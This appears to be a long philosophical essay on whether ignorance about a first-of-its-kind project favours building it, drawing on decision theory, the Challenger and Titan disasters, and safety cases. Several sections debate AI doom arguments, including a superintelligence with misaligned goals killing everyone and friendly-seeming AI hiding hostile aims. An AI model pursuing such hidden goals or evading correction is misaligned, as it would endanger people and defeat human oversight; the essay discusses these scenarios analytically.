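An unknown fault in the reactor is different. If the company builds the reactor, a fault that nobody has thought of could burst the vessel. The exact counterpart would be the same fault bursting the same vessel when the company doesn't build the reactor, which is impossible because there would be no vessel. Not building carries other dangers, perhaps because an older and dirtier plant stays open, but these have different causes, and nothing guarantees that they are as likely or as bad as the unknown fault.

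So the uncertainty that matters about a first-of-its-kind project is mostly complex. There are reasons to expect good surprises, such as what engineers will learn from running it, and reasons to expect bad ones, such as the amount of energy in the vessel. No long record of similar projects exists against which to weigh them. The director's claim that the surprises cancel is therefore a substantive claim about reactors, though he presented it as something that follows from knowing nothing. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is worse than she believes. If so, the director may not even have the old lady on his side.)

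Complex cluelessness isn't a reason to stop, either. Greaves points out that people face it when they decide whether to raise taxes, have children or give up caffeine. Most use their judgment and act, and someone paralysed by every such decision would seem to have something wrong with them.

### A range in place of a number

If no single probability is justified, advocates of *imprecise probabilities* give a range instead. They would say that a coin you have seen land heads in about half of a hundred tosses has a 50% chance of heads, but that a coin whose bias you know nothing about has a chance somewhere between 0 and 100%. Giving 50% for both would hide how much more you know about the first coin. The range is like the views of a committee in which each member assigns a single probability that the evidence allows.

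Suppose the evidence about the reactor is consistent with any chance of a fatal fault from 5% to 50%. The most optimistic committee member expects the company to gain 50 units by building, and the most pessimistic expects it to lose 400. Not building is worth zero, which lies between the two, so the committee can't say that building is better, worse or equally good.

Whether this leaves the chairman free to build depends on a further rule for making decisions with ranges, and philosophers disagree about which rule is correct. Greaves considers several. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless every member of the committee prefers the same alternative. The company may then build or not build, so the chairman has no argument against a director who votes no. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no member prefers an alternative. The company may then neither build nor refrain,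 although it has to do one or the other. Greaves thinks it more promising to treat it as indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. None of these rules favours building. A board that always followed its most pessimistic member would refuse, and one that always followed its most optimistic member would build, but either decision would reflect the board's attitude to risk rather than any evidence about the reactor.

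The company can usually narrow the range by running tests, but not if it started from complete ignorance. Suppose a trial goes well, and that this was ten times as likely with a sound reactor as with a faulty one. A member who began at a 50% chance of a fault drops to about 9%, but one who began at 99% drops only to about 91%, and one who began at 99.99% barely moves. If the range ran all the way from 0 to 100% before the trial, it still does afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. It suggests that people who say they know nothing at all about a project can't quite mean it, because if they did, no trial could teach them anything.

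Some philosophers reject ranges altogether. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that ranges allow foolish choices. Someone might be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one that wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and one that does the reverse. If his range is completely open, he can't rank either bet against refusing it, so he might turn down both, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Others found rules for choosing with ranges that forbid refusing both bets, as Elga acknowledged, but those rules have odd results in other cases. Even if Elga is right, that wouldn't help the chairman, who would have to give a single probability and justify it.

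### Chicken Little

People also appeal to unknown unknowns to oppose projects. In May 2016 Peter Reynosa, a poet and painter, argued in the *Huffington Post* that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world through "unknown unknowns". The philosopher Robert Crease replied in *Unknown unknowns* (2016), a column for the magazine Physics World, that this was a fallacy. He compared it to the fable of Chicken Little, who is hit by an acorn and tells the other animals that the sky is falling. In Crease's version, she raises the alarm because an acorn *could have* hit her.

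Reynosa had borrowed the phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, who used it in February 2002 when a reporter asked for evidence that Iraq might supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. On Crease's reading, Rumsfeld was implying that the unknown unknowns were enough to justify an invasion. So people have used the same appeal to call for shutting down a machine and for starting a war. Their opponents could have used it just as well, because an invasion has unknown unknowns of its own, and physicists who close a collider may never learn something that would one day have saved lives.

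Crease is right about the bare appeal, but his explanation of what is wrong with it goes too far. He distinguishes established probabilities, which are based on sound principles and observed frequencies, such as those for coin tosses and human mortality, from "fictive" ones, which are derived from assumptions without data from similar cases. He thinks it would be folly to act on the second sort, so he dismisses calculations that give a non-zero chance of the collider producing something dangerous. But nobody has observed frequencies for a machine that is the first of its kind, so a rule that bars a critic's estimate that the machine is dangerous also bars the builder's estimate that it is safe. Physicists have in fact made detailed arguments for the collider's safety, which should be judged on their merits. Crease also ends by asserting that investigating the world is far safer than not investigating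 it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about whether the surprises will be good or bad, and he gives no evidence for it in the column.

Appealing to unknown unknowns alone therefore supports neither starting a project nor stopping it. The chairman also needs a reason to think this reactor's surprises are likely to be good, perhaps that earlier designs turned out safer than their builders predicted. The engineer needs a reason to think they are likely to be bad, perhaps that a reactor has more ways to go wrong than to go right. These reasons are claims about reactors, so each side can ask the other for evidence.

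## The case that ignorance counts against the project

If a reactor has more ways to go wrong than to go right, the engineer has the start of an argument against building it. Suppose a bicycle lock has 10,000 possible codes, one of which opens it. A man who has forgotten his code dials 4071 and says that nobody knows it won't work. That is true, but his chance of opening the lock is only one in 10,000. If he remembered the first two digits, it would be one in 100. The less he knows, the more wrong codes remain alongside the one right code, and the less likely he is to open the lock.

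Yudkowsky used the small-target argument against people who compared their projects to lottery tickets. If few of the possible designs work, a builder who does not know which ones do will probably choose one that fails. The chance of success depends on how much the builder knows. Suppose one reactor design in a thousand is sound. A company that picks at random has a 0.1% chance of picking a sound one. If its engineers are fifty times as likely to settle on any given sound design as on any given unsound one, the chance is about 5%. If they are a thousand times as likely, it is about 50%.

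The argument is compatible with the view that ignorance alone is no reason for or against a project, because it also relies on the knowledge that working designs are rare. A painter choosing a colour for the reactor's fence doesn't know which colours will work either, but almost all of them will.

Even if few of the possible designs would work, a project is dangerous only if the others tend to do harm. Yudkowsky believes they do in the case of superintelligence, but the engineer would have to argue it separately for reactors. Most ways of joining steel and pipe produce something that does nothing, which wouldn't hurt the town.

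### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument is *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Beth, a researcher, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon may not end up there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can aim at the Moon, go up and adjust the course on the way. He asks, "Can you prove that a spaceplane aimed at the moon won't go there?"

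Neither Beth nor anyone else in her world can calculate a realistic flight. She has worked only on drastically simplified cases, which strongly suggest that the rocket will miss, and she sees no reason why real complications would make the trip easier. Alfonso proposes aiming at the place where the Moon will be when he arrives, then adding steering fins, and asks whether she can prove that no design of that kind will work. When she asks him to sketch the path his rocket would follow, he says that it goes from the Earth to the Moon.

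If a proposal has many plausible parts, feels as if it might work, and nobody has convincingly explained how it would fail, Beth gives it roughly a 0% chance of reaching the Moon. If it seems extremely solid and well understood, she might go as high as 85%. When Alfonso asks whether uncertainty automatically means failure, she answers that she wants a description of a simplified flight that is definite enough for other people to find the mistake in it. It doesn't have to be a mathematical proof.

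She also complains about people who bring her enormous flowcharts of gears and rudders. Whenever she tries to explain why their rocket might miss, they say theirs won't do that. This is probably the dialogue's most useful observation about the chairman's reply. Critics need details to refute a plan, so a builder can most easily say "you do not know it cannot work" when he has worked out the fewest.

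The Moon covers only about one part in 200,000 of the sky, so a rocket fired in a random direction would probably miss it. Alfonso can see the Moon and isn't choosing a direction at random, but he will still miss because he is wrong about how rockets move. A builder with a mistaken theory can therefore do as badly as one who guesses.

The dialogue is persuasive partly because every reader already knows Beth is right. If Alfonso had wanted to cross the English Channel, his plan to take off and steer by eye would have been reasonable. Louis Blériot made that crossing in 1909 without a compass. Beth's two percentages aren't based on any record of past proposals. She even says that an idea without a rigorous argument behind it *definitely* won't work, which is false as a general rule. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot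 published a theory of heat engines. Beth does limit her claim to unusually difficult fields, but a builder can then ask how she knows his project belongs to one.

Her work on cannonballs gives her a better argument. Her institute is trying to find the speed and angle at which an ideal cannonball would circle a perfectly round, airless Earth without hitting the ground. Nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, but people who could land a rocket there would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The engineer could make a similar argument to the board by asking the design team to predict the temperature in a vessel the size of a kettle. If they get it badly wrong, that is much better evidence about the full-size reactor than a general remark about how little anyone knows.

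### Default-success and default-failure

A LessWrong post, *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, offers a way to tell projects like Blériot's from projects like Alfonso's. A *default-success* task goes well unless several things go wrong together. Modern aviation is an example, since an accident often requires bad weather, poor communication and a pilot who doesn't follow the checklist. A *default-failure* task goes wrong unless people get a great deal right. A programmer's first attempt at something unfamiliar usually crashes, and fixing one bug doesn't help much because a second is enough to crash it. The post classes first attempts as default-failure tasks, along with anything a competent opponent is trying to break, such as a computer network.

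It then describes an argument between Alice and Bob. Alice thinks artificial general intelligence will probably end in catastrophe, because every plausible scenario she has heard of ends that way. Bob tells her that people are bad at predicting new technology, so she should lower her estimate. In one real conversation of this kind, Bob put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and Alice put it at about 10%. In another, Bob said 10% and Alice said 90%.

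According to the post, Alice and Bob disagree about what kind of task the project is, not about how uncertain the future is. If a passenger hears that nobody can say exactly how his flight will go, he has no reason to get off, because flights usually go well. But a company's head of computer security who thinks its system is almost certainly insecure would get no comfort from hearing that she doesn't completely understand it, because whatever she has misunderstood is unlikely to make the system safer than she thinks. Bob would therefore do better to give concrete reasons for optimism than to tell Alice that she can't be sure.

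The post accepts that uncertainty can lower an estimate of risk. Suppose that Alice's picture of the world implies a 99% chance of catastrophe. She should allow for the picture being wrong. She expects most technical surprises to be bad, but governments might regulate more than she expects, or safety research might go faster. If all such possibilities add up to 10%, her final figure is 90%. The post calls this adjustment "kind of sketchy". It also cites people who said in February 2020, with about 90% confidence, that covid would be a disaster. They got details wrong but were right overall. Their example shows that such confidence can be justified, though people remember the alarms that came true better than the ones that didn't.

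Readers objected in the comments that nobody can call a task default-failure without already having a model of it, and that this model is what Bob doubts. The post's author agreed that it makes no sense to call AI default-failure without reasons for doing so, and added that the post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic. Another commenter imagined a huge bomb made of a hypothetical, highly reactive chemical. A sceptic may doubt that anyone can make the chemical, or that it would react at all, without thinking that the bomb would be easy to defuse.

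Doubt about whether AI is a default-failure task affects Alice's estimate in a way that ignorance about the details does not. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 90% chance if it is one and 1% if it isn't. If she is only 60% sure that it is, her overall estimate should be about 54%. Similarly, the engineer's pessimism depends on a runaway reaction being possible.

### Ten requirements, and five more

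Suppose the reactor must meet ten independent requirements, such as a sound vessel and a reliable pump, and the company has a 90% chance of meeting each. The chance that it meets all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A board that considered the requirements one by one might still be confident in the project, because each is likely to be met.

Suppose there are five more requirements that nobody has thought of, and the company happens to meet each of these with probability 0.9 as well. The overall probability falls to 21%. Even that is optimistic, since people seldom do as well on requirements they don't know about. If the company has only an even chance of meeting each of the five, the overall probability is about 1%, close to Beth's "roughly 0%".

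The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. The list could be too long instead of too short, and if five of the original ten requirements turn out to be unnecessary, the chance of success is 59%. The requirements also may not be independent. If the company's engineers are equally likely to be superb and meet all ten requirements, or mediocre and meet each with probability 0.8, the average for each requirement is still 0.9, but the chance of meeting all ten rises to about 55%. A builder can also apply the same multiplication to his critic's argument. If her predicted disaster requires six things to happen, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it, it has only a 5% chance of happening that way, although there may be other ways it could happen.

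In a podcast interview in early 2023, Yudkowsky said that he was certainly wrong about something. But he argued that when people build their first rocket, it would be surprising if a mistake made it go "twice as high, on half the fuel". Designers assume that the parts will work, so an error in the design will reduce performance more often than improve it.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that the effect of a mistake depends on who made it. If the engineers building a rocket are wrong about something, its chances go down. Pope compared Yudkowsky to an outside commentator who lists reasons the rocket is doomed, and whose mistakes would mean its chances are better than he says. Pope could imagine one position that would make sense of the remark. Someone might start with a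 one-in-a-million chance of survival, before looking at any specific evidence, and then find arguments that raised it to one in 10,000. If one of those arguments turned out to be wrong, that would be bad news. Pope didn't think this matched what Yudkowsky had said elsewhere, but a person who started from the small-target argument could reach that position.

A commenter under Pope's post gave what is probably the main reply to this line of thought. People assessing a hard technical project in advance list the problems and then look for solutions, and they can easily notice a problem but miss a clever way to solve it. Someone who foresees that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spacecraft, but not that engineers will invent better heat-resistant tiles, would be too pessimistic.

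Suppose the reactor company can repair 70% of its failures in time. The chance of failing any one requirement then drops from 0.1 to 0.03, and the chance of meeting all fifteen rises from 21% to 63%. That is a large improvement, and it comes from solutions that nobody can describe beforehand, but 63% is still below the 90% chance that the board needs to break even. If every unmet requirement is fatal, the company would have to repair about 93% of its failures to reach 90%.

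Another reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that builders rarely solve a problem by accident. Thomas Edison would have been unlikely to find tungsten for his light bulbs without thinking hard about filaments, and in fact the change to tungsten took decades. The two comments are compatible. Unforeseen solutions do turn up, but usually because somebody has noticed the problem and has time to work on it.

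### From 0.0% to 0.0%

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a dialogue about why a builder may not be entitled to assume even that his project has at least a 10% chance of working. Amber has invested in a company that wants to make drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, isn't worried that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, because he won't program them to do that. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, and says that even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be valuable.

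Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If she is very polite and he takes some of her advice, she might quintuple his chances and bring the odds against him to 200,000 to 1. Rounded to a tenth of a percent, his chance of success would still be 0.0%.

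The same fivefold improvement does much more for a project with better prospects:

| Chance before | Chance after the odds improve fivefold |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 95% | 99% |

On a graph, these chances follow an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Mr. Topaz would need almost nine fivefold improvements in a row to reach an even chance.

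The mathematics is right, but Coral's odds of a million to one are a guess about a man she has never met, and she admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged the project and that its real chance of success is 15%. That possibility alone adds 0.15% to the overall chance of success, which is 1,500 times her estimate. Anyone who gives such long odds has to be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning, and few people are ever that sure about a new machine. Mr. Topaz's project is still hopeless at 0.15%, but "roughly 0%" usually describes what a critic's model implies rather than what the critic should believe after allowing for mistakes in the model.

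### How designers choose

The small-target argument assumes that the builder's choice has little to do with which designs work. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, attacks this assumption by comparing the case for AI doom with a favourite argument of creationists. They count the possible proteins, note that only a tiny fraction do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking them at random, and things that work tend to resemble one another. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so turning one into the other is far easier than making either from scratch.

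Gyges thinks Yudkowsky and MIRI make the same mistake when they stress how vast the space of possible minds is. Developers start from systems they already have and train them on data that people produced, rather than drawing a mind from that space at random. Pope adds that the minds anyone could realistically build fill a very small part of the space, and that many of them would resemble human minds more than the size of the whole space suggests. He and Nora Belrose also pointed out in a separate essay that a similar counting argument would "prove" that neural networks never learn anything general. Far more of the possible networks memorise their training examples than find the pattern in them, yet trained networks often find the pattern.

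This is a good objection to relying only on a count of possible designs. The company's engineers will copy most of their reactor from reactors that work, so it hardly matters how many absurd ones could be drawn. But the objection doesn't show that the engineers will choose well. Many different goals might lead an AI system to behave the same way during training, in which case good behaviour in training wouldn't show which goal it had. Gyges allows that things could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand what they already have. A builder can be ignorant of both, so not knowing how a design could fail counts more against a builder the further the design departs from anything that has worked.

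Pope also doubts that rockets and computer security are good guides to AI. A rocket will probably fail if one part is swapped for another, whereas researchers can often exchange pieces of a neural network without much effect. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He sees no such opponent in the training of an AI system, so a method that gave it good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution. If he is right, training lacks one of the two features that mark a default-failure task. He also offers a little evidence about the other feature, first attempts. To illustrate how hard such things are, Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two networks compete, could not have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they did, in less than a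 day. One success doesn't show how often first attempts work, but it suggests that Yudkowsky can misjudge what is difficult in this field.

### The dispute over a book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

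That November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables where it should offer evidence. They founded Mechanize, a company working on automating jobs, and critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. By their count, the chapter with the book's main argument spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, and cites effectively no research. They think a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems can't be tested, though they don't ask for proof from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. They also say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

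Barnett and colleagues also parody the small-target argument. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that most goals that could lead an AI to act friendly would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard enough. In the parody, a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, and since most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, perhaps she means to poison everybody. Barnett and colleagues say this idea is implausible without specific evidence of such a plot, and so is the idea that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous aims.

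The joke exposes the weakness of counting goals without asking how people or machines come to have them. But people trust the cookies because they know a great deal about coworkers, very few of whom are poisoners. No comparable record exists for machines more capable than people, just as none exists for Alexander's starship. The essay is strongest where it gives positive evidence, observing that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. How far this evidence applies to more powerful systems depends on whether people will still be able to correct mistakes.

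Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a direct reply. The LessWrong user S.K. answers the essay point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it is unsurprising that none has tried. If so, both sides should expect today's chatbots to be friendly, and their friendliness is weak evidence for either side. S.K. adds that a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, even with an 80% chance of utopia. That claim is far easier to defend than the one in the book's title, and it would be enough to defeat the chairman's reply.

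A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is a fair defence of reasoning ahead of the evidence, but it doesn't support much confidence in the conclusion, since each step in the reasoning adds another chance of error.

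Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with about 90% of the book, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He disputed some steps in its reasoning but stressed that its conclusions are overdetermined, meaning that there is more than one sufficient reason to believe them. As with the programmer's second bug, an optimist who refutes one argument for disaster still has to deal with the next. But having several arguments makes the conclusion more secure only if they are independent. If they all assume, for example, that training cannot reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend, an error in that assumption would weaken all of them.

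## The case that a claim of safety needs evidence of its own

Critics who say that disaster is likely have to defend that claim. But when the chairman tells the town that the plant is safe, the engineer at the reactor company can ask for his evidence even if she has no theory of why reactors fail. "The plant is safe" is a claim about steel and chemicals, just as "the plant will explode" is, and her running out of objections is not evidence for it.

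### Locke's debater and Walton's search

John Locke gave the argument from ignorance its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He listed it among the ways people win debates without proving anything. The debater demands that his opponent either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. Locke replied that the debater isn't right just because his opponent knows of nothing better. The chairman does much the same as this debater when he presents his plan and challenges the engineer to prove that it will fail. If she can't, the board learns that her knowledge has limits, but it gets very little evidence that the reactor is safe.

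The term "argument from ignorance" now also covers believing something because nobody has disproved it. In a standard example from 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy held it against a government employee that nothing in the files disproved his Communist connections. The same files presumably contained nothing to disprove many other accusations, so the lack of disproof was not evidence for this one.

In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton argued that many arguments from ignorance are reasonable. Suppose a traveller reads the departure board, sees no train to York, and concludes that there isn't one. He is probably right, because the board lists every train. On Walton's account, such an argument works when we would know about something if it were true. The chairman would therefore have to say that if the reactor had a fatal fault, the engineer could have proved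 it by now, which is hard to believe of a design nobody has run.

People also have good reason to presume some things without evidence. An instructor at a shooting range treats every gun as loaded until somebody has opened it and looked. This is a rule for acting when he doesn't know, not an estimate of how many guns are loaded. He chose it because mistaking a loaded gun for an empty one is much worse than the reverse.

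### Who loses when nobody can prove anything

Courts, laboratories and launch teams have reasons to set the burden of proof differently. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because most people think it worse to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one. In a civil dispute over money, a mistake is about equally bad either way, so claimants usually have to show only that their account is more likely true than not.

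A scientist who announces a new effect has to show that it exists, because a false discovery may waste other people's time for years, while waiting for a better experiment often does little harm. Statistical tests therefore usually start by assuming there is no effect. This convention can cause trouble when the effect is an injury, because a company that tests a drug on too few people to detect liver damage can truthfully report that it found no significant harm. The people who suspect harm then have to prove it, though perhaps nobody decided that they should.

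For a launch or a reactor, who should bear the burden of proof depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If neither side brings evidence, the board has only its prior, and it should build if that prior puts the chance of a fatal fault below the break-even point of 10%. So logic alone doesn't require builders to prove safety. Whether they should have to depends on how much they could destroy and how often things of that kind go wrong, and it would be unreasonable to require proof for a new design of bicycle rack. It also makes practical sense to put the burden on the company, which will collect the profits, owns the drawings and can test a vessel that the town can't look inside.

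Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that new drugs are safe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that rule to hold up thalidomide from 1960 because the maker's data didn't satisfy her. The rule didn't require her to prove that the drug harmed unborn children, which she couldn't have done. By the time doctors discovered that harm, late in 1961, thalidomide had injured thousands of babies in other countries. Her success doesn't show how many good drugs the same rule has delayed.

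### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster against hot gas. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past a seal on that flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that the cold rings would seal too late. He compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

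The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony about the telephone conference that followed. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, and that the soot was blacker.

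NASA's managers had arguments too. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, thought a second ring would hold if the first was slow to seal, and he cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though neither test used a real joint. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit the day before a launch, after 24 flights without one. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the contractor's recommendation not to launch, but that he wouldn't go against it.

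Thiokol's staff left the call for a discussion that was meant to take five minutes but lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the company rejoined the call, it recommended launching, saying that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive.

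The data were inconclusive, so they ruled out a launch if Thiokol had to show that the boosters would work, but allowed one if it had to show that they would fail. Lund told the Commission that his company had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that on this evening "the roles kind of switched". He said they had tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, but "we couldn't prove absolutely" that it wouldn't. In other words, Lund had accepted the chairman's reply as a reason to change his advice.

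*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, later pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them had held. Boisjoly agreed. He had known only that the boosters were about to operate in colder conditions than on any previous flight, which under the usual rule would have been enough to stop the launch.

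The Commission's own finding about the burden of proof concerned another problem, the ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, couldn't predict where the ice would go when the engines lit. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, told NASA that serious damage was probably unlikely but that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. The Commission said NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove the launch unsafe. It also found that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident.

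The Commission blamed Thiokol's managers for changing their position on the O-rings to please a major customer. It also found that the engineers' objections never reached the officials who made the final decision. The reversed burden of proof was therefore one failure among several. Lund's account of it partly excuses him, and Hardy remembered the discussion as much like those before earlier flights. But Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch throughout, also said that the burden had been reversed.

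### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 by working engineers to 1 in 100,000 by NASA's managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

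The managers had little evidence for their figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, was responsible for protecting people on the ground from stray rockets. He had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA's officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

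Feynman found the same habit in how officials treated damage. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut about three times as deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. According to the Commission's history of the joint, managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

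The engineers disagreed among themselves too. Those at the manufacturer of the shuttle's main engines estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of engine failure, while those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. NASA went on to lose two of the shuttle's 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which supports the more pessimistic view. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been roughly one in a million.

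### *Titan*

Stockton Rush, head of the American company OceanGate, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the vessel, *Titan*, imploded on its way to the wreck, killing all five people on board, including Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) attributes the loss largely to OceanGate and Rush.

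Builders of deep-diving passenger submersibles normally ask a classification society, an independent body with published safety rules, to review the design and watch the tests. OceanGate never had *Titan* certified, and argued publicly in 2019 that outside checks would slow innovation. The acrylic window, a critical part, did have a depth rating, which The Jerusalem Post gave as 650 metres. Salina Post (2025) reported that the company called its passengers "mission specialists" to get around the rules for passenger vessels.

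Rush could cite earlier dives, but the Coast Guard's report, as Divernet quotes it, says he seemingly inflated the number the final hull had made, which gave customers a false impression of proven reliability. By Divernet's account, the vessel had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than scuba divers go, before it began carrying people to the *Titanic*.

An honest count of successful dives would also have been poor reassurance, because each deep dive squeezes the hull and may weaken it. The Maritime Executive reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, another American investigating agency, found that OceanGate had not properly worked out how long the hull would last. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as *Titan* returned to the surface, and sensors on the hull gave different readings afterwards. The Coast Guard found that the company had not properly investigated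 significant damage from earlier dives, according to Jalopnik's *Everything OceanGate Did To Doom Titan Submersible*.

The existing rules were not written with carbon-fibre hulls in mind, as a defender of Rush could say, but a builder whose material falls outside the rules needs more evidence of his own before he sells seats. Rush was willing to dive in *Titan* himself, which may have comforted his passengers. This showed that he believed in the vessel, but they still had no independent reason to share his belief.

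### What a safety case contains

A builder who accepts the burden of proof can meet it with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 men.

The chairman's safety case would begin with a definite claim, perhaps that a runaway reaction in this vessel, with this mixture, will not injure anyone in the town. The company would then argue that if the cooling fails, a relief valve will open and release the contents into a tank before the pressure can burst the vessel. The evidence might include measurements of the heat that small samples give off, calculations for the full vessel and a test of the valve at full flow. Finally, the company would list its remaining doubts. The samples may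 have been purer than the ingredients that will arrive by lorry, and perhaps nobody has tested the valve with the pipe partly blocked.

The engineer can now say which step she disbelieves, and the board can ask for the missing test. The safety case also shows the conditions under which it applies, so the company has to make the argument again if it changes the mixture.

Coral, the security expert who advised on the drone company, makes a related point in another dialogue from MIRI. She says that a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe, and that the story should depend on as few assumptions as possible. Amber suggests protecting a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. Coral points out that even using seven keys would add little, because an attacker who has found a way to read two hidden keys can probably read the others too. The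 computer should instead store only a scrambled version of each password. It can still check what a user types, but nobody can easily turn the scrambled version back into the password. Coral would still protect the file, in case the scrambling has a weakness.

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, gave his own industry similar advice, summed up in the slogan "What you don't have, can't leak." For the reactor, that might mean choosing a mixture that can't get hot enough to burst the vessel. The safety case would no longer depend on the valve opening in time.

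### When the safety case is only paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found it full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. A careful safety case would have given them a good chance of finding the danger before the fire.

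Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and call them "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made a deeper criticism. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and she thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Someone like Boisjoly would then be looking for faults from the start. But the burden of proof would have to stay on the company, because if his failure to find a fault were enough, the company would again be treating the lack of a known fault as evidence of safety.

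### "POC or GTFO"

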